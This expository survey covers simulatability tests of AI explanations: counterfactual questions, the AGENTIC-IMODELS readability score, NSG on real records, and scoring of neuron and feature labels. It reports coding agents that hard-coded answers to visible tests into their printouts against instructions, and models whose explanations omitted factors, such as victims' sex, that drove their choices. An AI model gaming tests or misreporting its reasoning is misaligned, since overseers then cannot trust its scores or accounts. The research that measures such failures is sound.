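Every simulator has to fill gaps in an explanation with its own knowledge, and a language model usually has more knowledge than a human participant. If a target explains that "Omnivores can use chopsticks", a reader must know that pigs are omnivores to predict its answer about pigs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* has annotators use ordinary human knowledge in such cases, since it would take too long to find out what the target believes about each animal. A model uses whatever it knows, so it may succeed with an explanation that would confuse most people, or predict so well unaided that the explanation makes little difference to its predictions.

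A model can also read more than a person without tiring. The human students in Hase and Bansal's study struggled to remember 16 examples, while the student models that Pruthi and colleagues trained learned from thousands, and GPT-4 could consult ten long scenarios and their explanations at once. An explanation that is too long or tedious for a person may still score highly when the predictor is a model.

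Models also start with different expectations from people. People predicting a film review classifier's output already have opinions about films, whereas GPT-4 seems to start with good expectations of how language models answer. In ALMANACS, GPT-4 without explanations easily beat always predicting the average when the target was a language model, but did worse than that baseline when the target was a formula.

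Finally, a model's instructions can change the score a lot, for example by allowing it to decline. Human participants are also sensitive to instructions, but researchers can at least ask them what they thought they were doing. In one case where a persuasive detail had turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, a January volunteer wrote that the target's explanation "already compares mail carriers to more dangerous jobs", and so expected the target to call police work dangerous.

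### When the intended reader is an AI

These differences matter less if the explanation is meant for an AI. Companies and researchers increasingly leave data analysis to agents, language models that write and run code on their own. These agents have to interpret the statistical models they fit. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat a fitted model as interpretable if a language model can answer questions about it after reading only its printed form.

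In one test, the researchers generate data from a known rule, in which the output is three times one input plus twice another, and fit a linear model. The printout includes the equation y = 2.98·x0 + 1.97·x1 + 0.03·x2 + 0.01. GPT-4o reads it and has to say what the model predicts when x0 is 2 and the others are 0. The answer is 5.97, and GPT-4o passes if it comes close enough. The score is the share of such tests that it passes. There are 200 of them in six groups:

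| Group | Tests | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Which input matters most? |
| Point simulation | 43 | What does the model predict for this case? |
| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | How much does the prediction change if one input rises by 1? |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | What value of this input would produce a given prediction? |
| Structural understanding | 28 | Above what value does the prediction cross a given level? |
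| Complex functions | 37 | What does the model predict when the data involve thresholds or interactions? |

A printout can contain all the necessary information and still be hard to use. For example, GPT-4o could predict the linear model's output but failed when it had to work backwards from an output to an input.

Singh and colleagues had coding agents design new kinds of statistical model, using the score as feedback alongside predictive accuracy on 65 datasets. The agents saw 43 of the tests, and the researchers held back the other 157 to check whether the designs were readable. Some designs failed this check because agents had written the answers to the 43 tests into the printouts, despite being told not to. Those models did much worse on the held-out tests. Among the remaining models, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.65. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers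 had first removed the models whose scores dropped most on the held-out tests.

One of the best designs predicted almost as well as the most accurate standard model and passed 71% of the held-out tests, compared with 17% for the standard model. The new models also helped four agents built on other language models. GPT-4o graded the agents' analyses for 13 data-analysis problems against expert work, and access to the new models raised their quality by between 8% and 73%. Giving similar prominence to existing packages of interpretable models made little difference. This is good evidence that the score measures something useful to AI readers in general.

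Even so, a model's readability to AI depends on which AI is reading it. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o as the reader, the statistical models' scores remained strongly correlated (0.83), but some fell sharply. One standard method dropped from 0.53 to 0.15. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the printout lacked the information, while GPT-4o would guess and was sometimes right.

Singh and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether the score also reflects human understanding. There is some reason to expect an overlap between what helps the AI predictor and what helps people, because the successful designs kept their printouts short by limiting the number of inputs, rules or branches, and human readers benefit from brevity too. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment study, people predicted a two-feature formula's output best and an eight-feature formula's output worst.

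But the score could easily underestimate or overestimate how well people would understand a model. The explainable boosting machine, a method whose results people usually read as a graph for each input, passed only 49% of the held-out tests in one comparison, and its score fell to almost nothing when GPT-5.4 was the reader. This shows that its printed text is hard for a language model to use, but it doesn't show that people can't read the graphs. The score could also be too high, because a language model can work through a dozen-term equation that few people would have the patience to evaluate even once. Calculating the right answer is also a limited kind of understanding. In the apartment study, people who could see the formula were worse than others at noticing an absurd price.

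## Predicting a model's answers from its own explanations

A language model can produce an explanation for any answer it gives. Counterfactual simulation checks whether the explanation also fits the model's answers to related questions. Researchers write these questions or prompt a language model to write them. A simulator uses the explanation to predict the original model's answers, and the researchers then ask that model the questions to check the predictions.

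In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it said no. The explanation was factually correct and coherent, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer.

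### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* introduced two scores for this test. Both use only simulatable questions, which are related questions to which the explanation implies an answer.

precision = correct predictions ÷ simulatable questions

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of simulatable questions

Suppose a language model writes five follow-ups to the BLT question. Two of them, about couscous and train fares, are excluded because the explanation implies nothing about their answers. The other three ask whether pork belly, pepperoni and ham are hard to find in Casablanca, and the simulator predicts "yes" for each. If GPT-4 answers yes for pepperoni and ham but no for pork belly, two of the three predictions are correct, so precision is 67%. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions, as rated by a program. If the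 three pairs are rated 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.7 and generality is 0.3.

An explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, the explanation is general, since it implies an answer about every bird, but it is imprecise if the model also says that penguins can't fly. In the study's data, the two scores were almost uncorrelated.

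The targets were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On factual yes-or-no questions, where people were the simulators, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. On choosing the better of two replies, where GPT-4 was the simulator, precision was between 85% and 93%. The researchers considered the results on factual questions poor, since random guessing would score 50%. They found no clear difference in precision between a chain of thought and a justification written after the answer, although they had expected the chain of thought to be more precise because it comes first and can influence the answer.

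The score could also detect bad explanations. Precision fell from 83% to 38% when a model had to justify the answer it had not chosen. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility, however, had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02). The raters agreed with one another only moderately (a correlation of about 0.38), but that is far too much agreement for noise in the ratings to explain the result. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to improve precision.

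The precision figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* added one for the same kind of factual question, and GPT-4's explanations raised people's accuracy only 2 points above it. Precision also counts only the questions that a simulator chooses to answer, so the explanation may contribute very little to a precision in the eighties.

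The higher scores for choosing between replies may be partly due to easy questions. The researchers gave the language model that wrote the follow-up questions some examples to imitate. In several of these examples, one reply is detailed and the other is perfunctory, such as a suggestion to look for videos on YouTube. Even without an explanation, a simulator could guess which reply GPT-4 would prefer.

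Generality scores depend on how the follow-up questions are generated. On the factual task, the score was 0.30 with follow-ups from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, and 0.15 with follow-ups from an older program that edits the original question without using the explanation. Generality scores are therefore comparable only between explanations tested with the same method of generating questions.

### Summaries and medical advice

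A simulator can't predict the exact wording of a summary as it can a "yes", so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored predictions about a text's content in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. They had GPT-4 Turbo explain how it summarised a news article, then break the explanation into short units, such as "key event" and "quotes". A new article is simulatable if it contains every unit. Precision is the share of the units that appear in GPT-4 Turbo's summary of the new article.

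For medical advice, the units are either details about the patient, such as persistent nasal discharge, or suggested actions. A new patient's question is simulatable if it includes all of those details, and precision is the share of the suggested actions that reappear in the new advice.

Six students did the checking, with these results:

| | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable new inputs | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
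| Precision, explanation before the output | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, explanation after the output | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generality | 0.49 to 0.52 | 0.20 to 0.26 |

A larger run, with GPT-4 Turbo as the checker, gave similar results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice.

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe their behaviour better on tasks that depend on skill, such as summarising, than on tasks that depend on knowledge. A small change in a medical question can also change the advice a great deal. For example, a model might suggest that someone who sometimes has chest pain during exercise warm up properly and exercise less hard. If the person adds that they have just started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it.

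The gap between the tasks may be smaller than these figures suggest. The prompt for news summaries required abstract explanations and included a warning that overly specific ones would be heavily penalized. One example explanation in the prompt says to start with the subject's key decision or action and then outline the major outcomes. Almost any competent news summary does this, so a reader could have predicted much of the content without an explanation. The study had no baseline to show how much.

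The medical score may be too harsh. GPT-4 Turbo broke down only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of those for news. The scoring rule also requires every suggestion to reappear, even if the new patient mentions something that ought to change the advice. In a check where GPT-4 Turbo could see the old explanation while writing its new outputs, precision was 1.00, so advice that follows an explanation can score well. But the check doesn't show whether a model *should* give one patient the advice it gave another.

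### Measuring the gain on real records

Mayne and colleagues wanted a test of faithfulness that would still work as models improved. Several earlier tests add a misleading hint to a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions using it. Newer models increasingly ignore such hints, which leaves these tests with little to measure. A test based on predicting a model's answers avoids this problem, because those answers will always depend on something in the question.

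The researchers converted seven well-known datasets into questions with two possible answers: whether a patient has heart disease, whether a patient has diabetes, whether breast cancer has come back, whether an employee will soon leave, whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a bank customer will open a term deposit, and which people a self-driving car should spare.

For the first six datasets, the researchers looked for real records that were nearly the same instead of writing altered inputs. They grouped numbers such as age into bands, then paired each record with others that differed in at most two features. They also chose these neighbours so that the true outcomes were mixed. The moral dilemmas have no table of features, so the researchers generated scenarios and paired ones with the same kinds of characters. They took 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all.

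In January 2026, they collected answers and explanations from 18 targets in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five other models or members of these families served as simulators. The simulators predicted each target's answers to the neighbouring cases with and without its explanations. The main score is Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

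NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For GPT-5.2, the simulators' average accuracy was 72.5% without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so NSG is 34.7%.

One case shows how an explanation can help. GPT-5.2 predicted that a saleswoman in an entry-level job would soon leave, and named her short tenure of under two years as the strongest risk factor. A similar employee in the data, also a woman, had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. After reading the explanation, all five simulators correctly predicted that GPT-5.2 would expect the second woman to stay.

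Explanations improved predictions for all 18 targets. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, and the gains before normalisation ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points. Very small models gave the least helpful explanations, but beyond a modest size, helpfulness showed no clear trend with size. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 28.4%, well below the much smaller Gemma. More time to reason helped slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made no clear difference for GPT-5.2.

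A simulator could not have done this well just by knowing the correct answers. GPT-5.2, for example, was right about heart disease in fewer than 60% of cases, so a simulator that diagnosed every case correctly would often have mispredicted its answers.

Part of the gain came from simulators predicting fewer changes that did not occur. When the target gave the same answer to both cases, simulators wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. An explanation can prevent this error by showing that the altered feature matters little to the target. It might also just make the simulator more likely to repeat the original answer, but if that were the whole effect, other models' explanations should have helped as much as the target's own, and they helped somewhat less.

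The size of the gain also depends on the simulator. With explanations, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, while that of Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger simulator, rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. Qwen also gained more as a share of its possible improvement, at 34% compared with Gemini's 23%. The comparison is rough because Gemini made only about a sixth as many predictions, but it suggests that the headline figures would be lower if all the simulators were strong.

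The gain also varied with the target's stated confidence. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations added 17 points when its stated confidence was high, 9 when it was medium and 3 when it was low. The other proprietary models showed a similar trend, although across all the targets high confidence did not mean the answer was more likely to be correct.

NSG varied most with the subject of the questions. Averaged over the target models, it was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. For some models, explanations of moral choices made the predictor less accurate. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, with a 95% confidence interval from about −45% to −17%. An overall NSG of 30% is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's explanations of its ethical judgments can be relied on.

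### Explanations that led every simulator astray

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. For the ten targets listed in their main comparison, the share of these explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model.

These figures may include errors that the explanation didn't cause. The definition doesn't require any simulator to have been right before reading the explanation, so the count can include cases where the target's behaviour was simply surprising. Some targets also give different answers when asked the same question again. No explanation of a single answer can make this variation fully predictable, but it accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models tested.

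The dilemma about the four men and four women is one of these cases. In the full version, the men are in a car whose brakes have failed, and the women are crossing the road on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to let the car run into a concrete barrier, killing the men. It explained that staying on the current path is "generally preferred over swerving" and that a car should not intentionally hit pedestrians if it has an alternative.

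Both reasons apply equally when the women are in the car and the men are on the crossing. Yet when the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also switched to swerving, after giving a similar explanation for its first choice. The paper's short version of the case attributes the phrase about "not taking active measures" to GPT-5.2, but in the full transcripts it comes from Claude's explanation. Each model answered each version only once, so either reversal could be chance, but it would be quite a coincidence for both to reverse in the same direction. More likely, the sex of the victims affected the choices and the explanations left it out.

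In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its long explanation treated her occupation as the main factor and discussed the gender pay gap, but did not mention race or marital status. For a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education, it predicted less than $50,000. The explanation clearly omitted something that affected the prediction, but we can't tell whether it was race, marital status or both, because both changed.

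The researchers suggest that such failures arise mostly because models have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to a task. Hidden social bias does not seem to be the usual cause. In the income questions, highly misleading explanations were about 50% more common when education differed between the two records, but no more common when race, sex or age differed. In the breast cancer questions, a difference in radiation therapy had the strongest effect.

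The test also has no good way to score an honest admission of uncertainty. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". If this was true, the explanation was faithful but did not help predict the next choice. To check, researchers would have to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers varied.

### How the choice of related questions affects the score

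All of these results depend on the related questions. Mayne and colleagues describe three ways in which a poor choice can spoil the test.

The change can be too small to expose a gap in the explanation, and many earlier tests alter only one word or feature at a time. Suppose a model treats high cholesterol as a warning sign only in patients over 60. If the original patient is 45 with normal cholesterol, changing either feature alone will not change the diagnosis, so an explanation that omits the combination will seem adequate. Only changing both features would reveal the omission. However, as the income case shows, a failure is harder to trace to its source when two features change.

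The change can also make a case incoherent. When the researchers applied an earlier method, which alters one concept at a time without adjusting related ones, it generated a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later, and an executive earning less than $3,000 a month. In a dilemma, it put four women inside the car and then had the car run them over on the crossing. A model's answer to such a question reveals little about how it handles real cases, and failing to predict that answer is weak evidence against an explanation. Using records of real cases avoids this problem.

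Finally, a question can test what the simulator knows about the world, or what it guesses that the target knows. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the example of a target asked whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. The target answers no, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. The explanation gives the pea's weight and shows that the target compares weights, but the simulator must also know that a dollar bill weighs about 1 gram and assume that the target believes this too. If the target thinks that a bill weighs half a gram, it will answer no, and the prediction will be wrong even though the target reasoned as it had explained.

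The researchers gave this question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as one example of a good follow-up, so the generated questions probably include others like it.

Using real neighbours reduces these problems, but researchers still have to decide how near a neighbour must be. When Mayne and colleagues raised the maximum number of differing features from one to three and then to five, NSG for Qwen3-32B fell each time. This is expected, since an explanation of one patient's diagnosis should be less informative about a very different patient. The reported range of 11% to 37% therefore depends on the limit used, which was two differing features.

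Most questions people ask language models don't come from a table, so they have no ready-made altered versions. For one such dataset, about social stereotypes, a language model wrote the altered versions, with a check that they were possible. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main study. The subject may explain the lower scores, since they are close to those for the moral dilemmas, but so may the different source of the altered questions, and the experiment can't separate the two.

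*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* offers a cleaner comparison because it varied the follow-up questions while keeping the explanations the same. No kind of follow-up consistently produced the largest gain. The weaker of the two model simulators usually gained most when the follow-up replaced a key term, while the stronger one gained more reliably when the follow-up strengthened or weakened a word like "all".

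The kind of follow-up also determined which errors the explanations corrected. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong, simulators often assumed it would give the same answer again. Reading GPT-4's explanation made them 20 to 30 points less likely to predict that wrong answer on follow-ups written by language models. On the controlled edits, the change ranged from a 15-point drop to a 1-point rise. Almost the opposite happened with the real records, where simulators without explanations expected too many changes and the explanations made them more cautious.

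Some follow-up questions change a condition that the explanation never discussed. GPT-4 explained that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and one of the study's volunteers read this explanation. The follow-up changed the conditions, and the volunteer wrote that they were not sure whether GPT-4 would still think so. Most explanations will look useless if a test is full of such questions, but they have almost nothing to add if it is full of near-paraphrases.

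### Attributions put into words

Hong and Roth used the same set of follow-up questions to compare target models' own explanations with attributions, which identify the parts of a passage that influenced an answer. They drew 1,204 pairs of questions from a dataset about Wikipedia passages, in which some questions look answerable but are not. For each passage, they took one question as the original and picked another at random as the follow-up. The models' own explanations were chains of thought and short justifications. The attributions were produced by altering parts of the passage and observing how the target's answer changed.

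Chains of thought helped GPT-5-mini, the simulator, far more than short justifications did, and the benefit of quoting the single most influential sentence fell in between. Quoting the three most influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Presentation also mattered. When the researchers added the most influential words to the top sentence, the gain fell to between 8 and 9 points, although the sentence was still there. When they had GPT-4o-mini turn the attribution into one fluent sentence, the gain fell to about 2 points. They conclude that fluency matters less than the information an explanation contains, and the rewriting probably discarded some of that information. With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, the chain of thought again helped most, adding 18 points for Llama 3, and the rewritten attribution added less than 1.

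The large advantage of the chain of thought is unusual. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found no clear difference between chains of thought and justifications written after the answer. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user was consistently more helpful than the reasoning trace, which was about five times as long.

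The tasks probably account for much of this. Mayne and colleagues asked their targets for a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors, which is close to what a simulator needs when one or two factors change. Hong and Roth asked for a concise justification of a single answer, then tested it on a randomly chosen question about the same passage. Such a justification is unlikely to mention anything relevant to the second question. A chain of thought may work through more of the passage, including something relevant to that question. In the example about the Office of Eastern Medicine, the target notes in its reasoning that the passage doesn't mention the office, which settles any other question about it. Chains of thought may therefore be the best choice for predicting answers about a shared text, but these results give little reason to prefer them for predicting a diagnosis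 or a moral choice.

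## Predicting neurons and features from short labels

When the explanation is a label, such as "years, specifically four-digit years", the simulator uses it to predict the activity of a neuron or feature on a text. Researchers can use almost any text, so they don't have to invent follow-up questions, and they can read the correct answer from the actual activations. This makes it practical to score very many labels, but each label's score depends heavily on how the researchers ran the test.

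### Explain, simulate and correlate

OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in 2023, with GPT-2 as the target and GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, reused the code and describe four steps for each neuron:

1. Run 60,000 excerpts of text through GPT-2 and record the neuron's activation on each token. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads, and each excerpt has 64 of them.
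2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, listing every token with its activation, and have it write a short label.
3. Give GPT-4 the label and some new excerpts without activations, and have it predict the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the label's score.

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's researchers first set negative activations to zero and rescaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10.

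Here is an invented example with six tokens. The label is "years", and the neuron responds strongly to 2003 but only weakly to 2004.

| Token | Sales | rose | in | 2003 | and | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The real activations average 2 and the predicted ones average 3. The correlation depends on how far each number lies from its row's average:

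Σ(real − 2)(predicted − 3) ÷ √(Σ(real − 2)² × Σ(predicted − 3)²) = 63 ÷ √(62 × 108) ≈ 0.77

With the better label "the year 2003", a simulator that predicted 9 for 2003 and 0 elsewhere would score 0.97. If it predicted activity only on 2004, it would score 0. Halving every prediction would not change the score, because correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their size.

A useless label should score about zero, which serves as a baseline. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) confirms this with a different simulator on 400 of the GPT-2 neurons. The average score was 0.197 with the right labels and 0.017 after the researchers shuffled the labels among the neurons.

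The result also depends on which new excerpts are used. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in *Automated Interpretability* that most neurons are rarely active. A handful of random excerpts may therefore contain almost no activity to predict, so OpenAI's researchers mixed random excerpts with ones that strongly activated the neuron. Each score uses five excerpts of each kind, so a simulator can get part of the score by telling the two kinds apart without knowing which token matters.

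### The scores in 2023

Most of the labels scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives the average score as 0.15. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". Scores were lower in GPT-2's later layers and dropped steeply for larger target models, the ones people most want to explain.

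Labels written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, but both scored low. People were also better simulators than GPT-4. A low score can therefore mean that the neuron has no simple description, that the label misses it, or that the simulator misapplied a good label, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The gap between human and AI explainers has probably closed since. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B, a freely available model, scored about as well as human ones, although these labels described features rather than neurons.

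OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the method. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or to something that people have no word for. The label describes only the text on which the neuron is active, not how its activity affects the rest of the network. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases. Because a label captures only a correlation, even one with a high score could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

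Labels with high scores were not always accurate on ordinary text either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) took 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them on new sentences. The neurons were active on only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the words and phrases that activated the neurons fitted the labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on a mention of Thursday and active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

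The test was strict in that it counted any positive activation as activity, while GPT-4 had written its labels from the strongest activations. But it also exposed mistakes that ten excerpts would usually miss, since the words that a label is wrong about may not appear in any of them. Among these 300 labels, a higher OpenAI score did not go with greater accuracy (the correlation was −0.1), though all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which weakens this evidence.

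Lee and colleagues give another reason to be careful with individual scores. They sampled neurons whose labels had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, had GPT-4 label them again, and used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator. The new average was only 0.23. The weaker simulator probably explains part of the drop, but some drop is expected with any noisy score, because neurons picked for scoring well once will tend to score worse the second time. Five of the researchers, looking at the activations, rated GPT-4's labels for neurons of this kind at about 4.4 out of 5, so labels that look right to people can still lead to poor predictions.

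Some of the difficulty comes from the neurons themselves. OpenAI's researchers also searched GPT-2's activations for directions that were easier to label, adjusting each direction to raise its score. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions averaged 0.72 in a layer where neurons averaged 0.15. The comparison favors the directions, because the researchers had fitted them to the test. Still, it suggested that neurons were a poor choice of unit, and most later work labels features instead.

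### Detection and fuzzing

An autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, so testing all their labels can take too much compute. Paulo and colleagues proposed several tests that need less, of which detection and fuzzing are the most widely used. They argue that a feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a label mostly needs to convey whether the feature is active, not how strongly.

In detection, the simulator reads a label and five passages, and answers yes or no to whether each passage activates the feature. With the tight-end label, it should answer yes for the Gronkowski passage and no for the one about *The Lord of the Rings*. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the test, considers this easier for a language model than predicting a number for every token, and closer to the kind of task such models have learned to do.

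In fuzzing, the simulator is given passages with some tokens marked and must judge whether the right tokens are marked. The correct answer is yes if the marks are on "tight end" in the Gronkowski passage, and no if they are on "about" and "men" in a sentence about coaches.

| | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the simulator predicts | Activation on every token | Whether the passage activates the feature | Whether the marked tokens are the active ones |
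| Does it have to find the active token? | Yes | No | No, only check the marks |
| Does strength of activation count? | Yes | No | No |
| Cost for 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B | $3,600 to $18,700 | $588 | $676 |

Simulation costs more when the simulator has to write out its predictions token by token. The cheaper method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide.

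A label can score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label described verbs that connect a subject with further information, usually in formal or descriptive writing. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the simulator could recognize "is needed" as the right sort of phrase to mark. It scored 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing, because such verbs occur almost everywhere and the label doesn't specify in which passages the feature responds to them.

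Another label, for web addresses that contain search parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. When a web address was marked, the simulator only had to recognise it as one. For simulation, it had to predict the activations itself by working out which part of the address mattered, but the label didn't include that information.

Across 800 labels, the rank correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and only 0.44 between detection and simulation. Detection and simulation disagreed partly because of the simulator. On a set of 100 features, their correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.38 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the simulation instead of Llama. But most of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between recognising the right kind of passage and finding the right token in it.

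Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 of the labels fitted passages in which the feature was active. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. With so few features, these differences are too small to show which test is best.

None of the tests is very strict about concepts that are close to the labelled one but outside it. The inactive passages in detection are random, so they seldom contain anything close to the labelled concept, and a label that is too broad can still score well. The simulator may also apply a label loosely. In the worked example that Paulo and colleagues put in the detection prompt, a passage about a tackle and a guard counts as a correct match for the tight-end label.

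Scores also depend on which passages the explainer is shown, so the same feature can look easy or very hard to explain. For one feature, the passages with the highest activations led to a label about buffers in the sense of barriers and protection, which scored 0.74 on detection. A broader sample produced a label that also mentioned "buff" and *Buffy*, and it scored 0.93. For another feature, the passages with the highest activations were about food and leftovers, and the resulting label scored 0.89. The broader sample led to a label about prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 0.54, barely better than chance.

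### How much the scores depend on the test

In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter. They labelled features from two targets, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and scored the labels with simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth test called purity. Purity checks whether a feature's strongest activations fall on passages that express the labelled concept. They then repeated the process while changing one thing at a time:

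- the collection of text: general web text from two sources, Wikipedia or computer code
- the random draw of ten passages from the 100 with the highest activations
- the explainer, which was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording of the label, using paraphrases with the same meaning

For comparison, they also scored three different designs of sparse autoencoder. Gemini Flash was the simulator throughout.

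They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, as opposed to changes in the same feature's score from one run to the next. At 1, every feature gets the same score each time. At 0, a feature's score in one run is no guide to its score in the next. (Estimates can fall slightly below 0, which also means no reliability.) Each cell gives the figure for Pythia and then for Apertus:

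| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation scores were not reliable across random draws of passages. One Pythia feature received almost the same label in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation scores were −0.18, −0.01, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.73. The labels were too similar to explain differences that large, so the differences must come from the passages.

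Detection was reliable when the explainer changed, with figures of 0.75 and 0.85, but not under a new draw. The first result helps anyone choosing between two similar explainers. The algebra feature's detection score of exactly 0.65 every time is weak evidence of reliability, because nearly all the features scored close to 0.6 in this experiment.

The case is less clear when the collection of text changes, because a feature may really behave differently in different kinds of text. One Pythia feature got labels about bacteria and disease from ordinary text, and a label about computer viruses from code. Each label scored well on the text it came from, and together they suggest a broader concept of infection. But scores were also unstable between the two collections of general web text, where a real difference in the feature's behavior is a much less plausible explanation.

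The autoencoder's design made comparatively little difference, accounting for between 0% and 15% of the variation in scores, depending on the test and the target. In seven of the eight combinations of test and target, the collection of text and the random draw together accounted for more than half. Some of these shares differ between the main text and the appendix, but not by enough to make the design the largest source of variation. The design with the lowest average simulation score on Pythia had the highest on Apertus. But all three are serious designs, and an autoencoder that had failed to learn anything useful might well have made a larger difference.

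### Was the test unusually noisy?

Some details suggest that van der Ben and colleagues found more instability than a larger or more careful test would have. In Pythia's five draws, the average simulation score over about 240 features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If each feature had received its own random passages, the differences between draws should have mostly averaged out. Apertus, a different model, produced nearly the same sequence: 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. This similarity is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so something common to all the features must have changed from draw to draw, perhaps because the same random numbers picked passages of the same rank for every feature.

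A shift like this lowers the intraclass correlation for the draws even if every feature keeps its rank. But the rankings also changed, and the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. So the conclusion about single features still holds, though the near-zero figures may make simulation in general look worse than it is.

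The simulation test may also have differed from OpenAI's. The researchers describe their test as predicting activations token by token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for only one number per passage. A correlation over a few passages is much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens.

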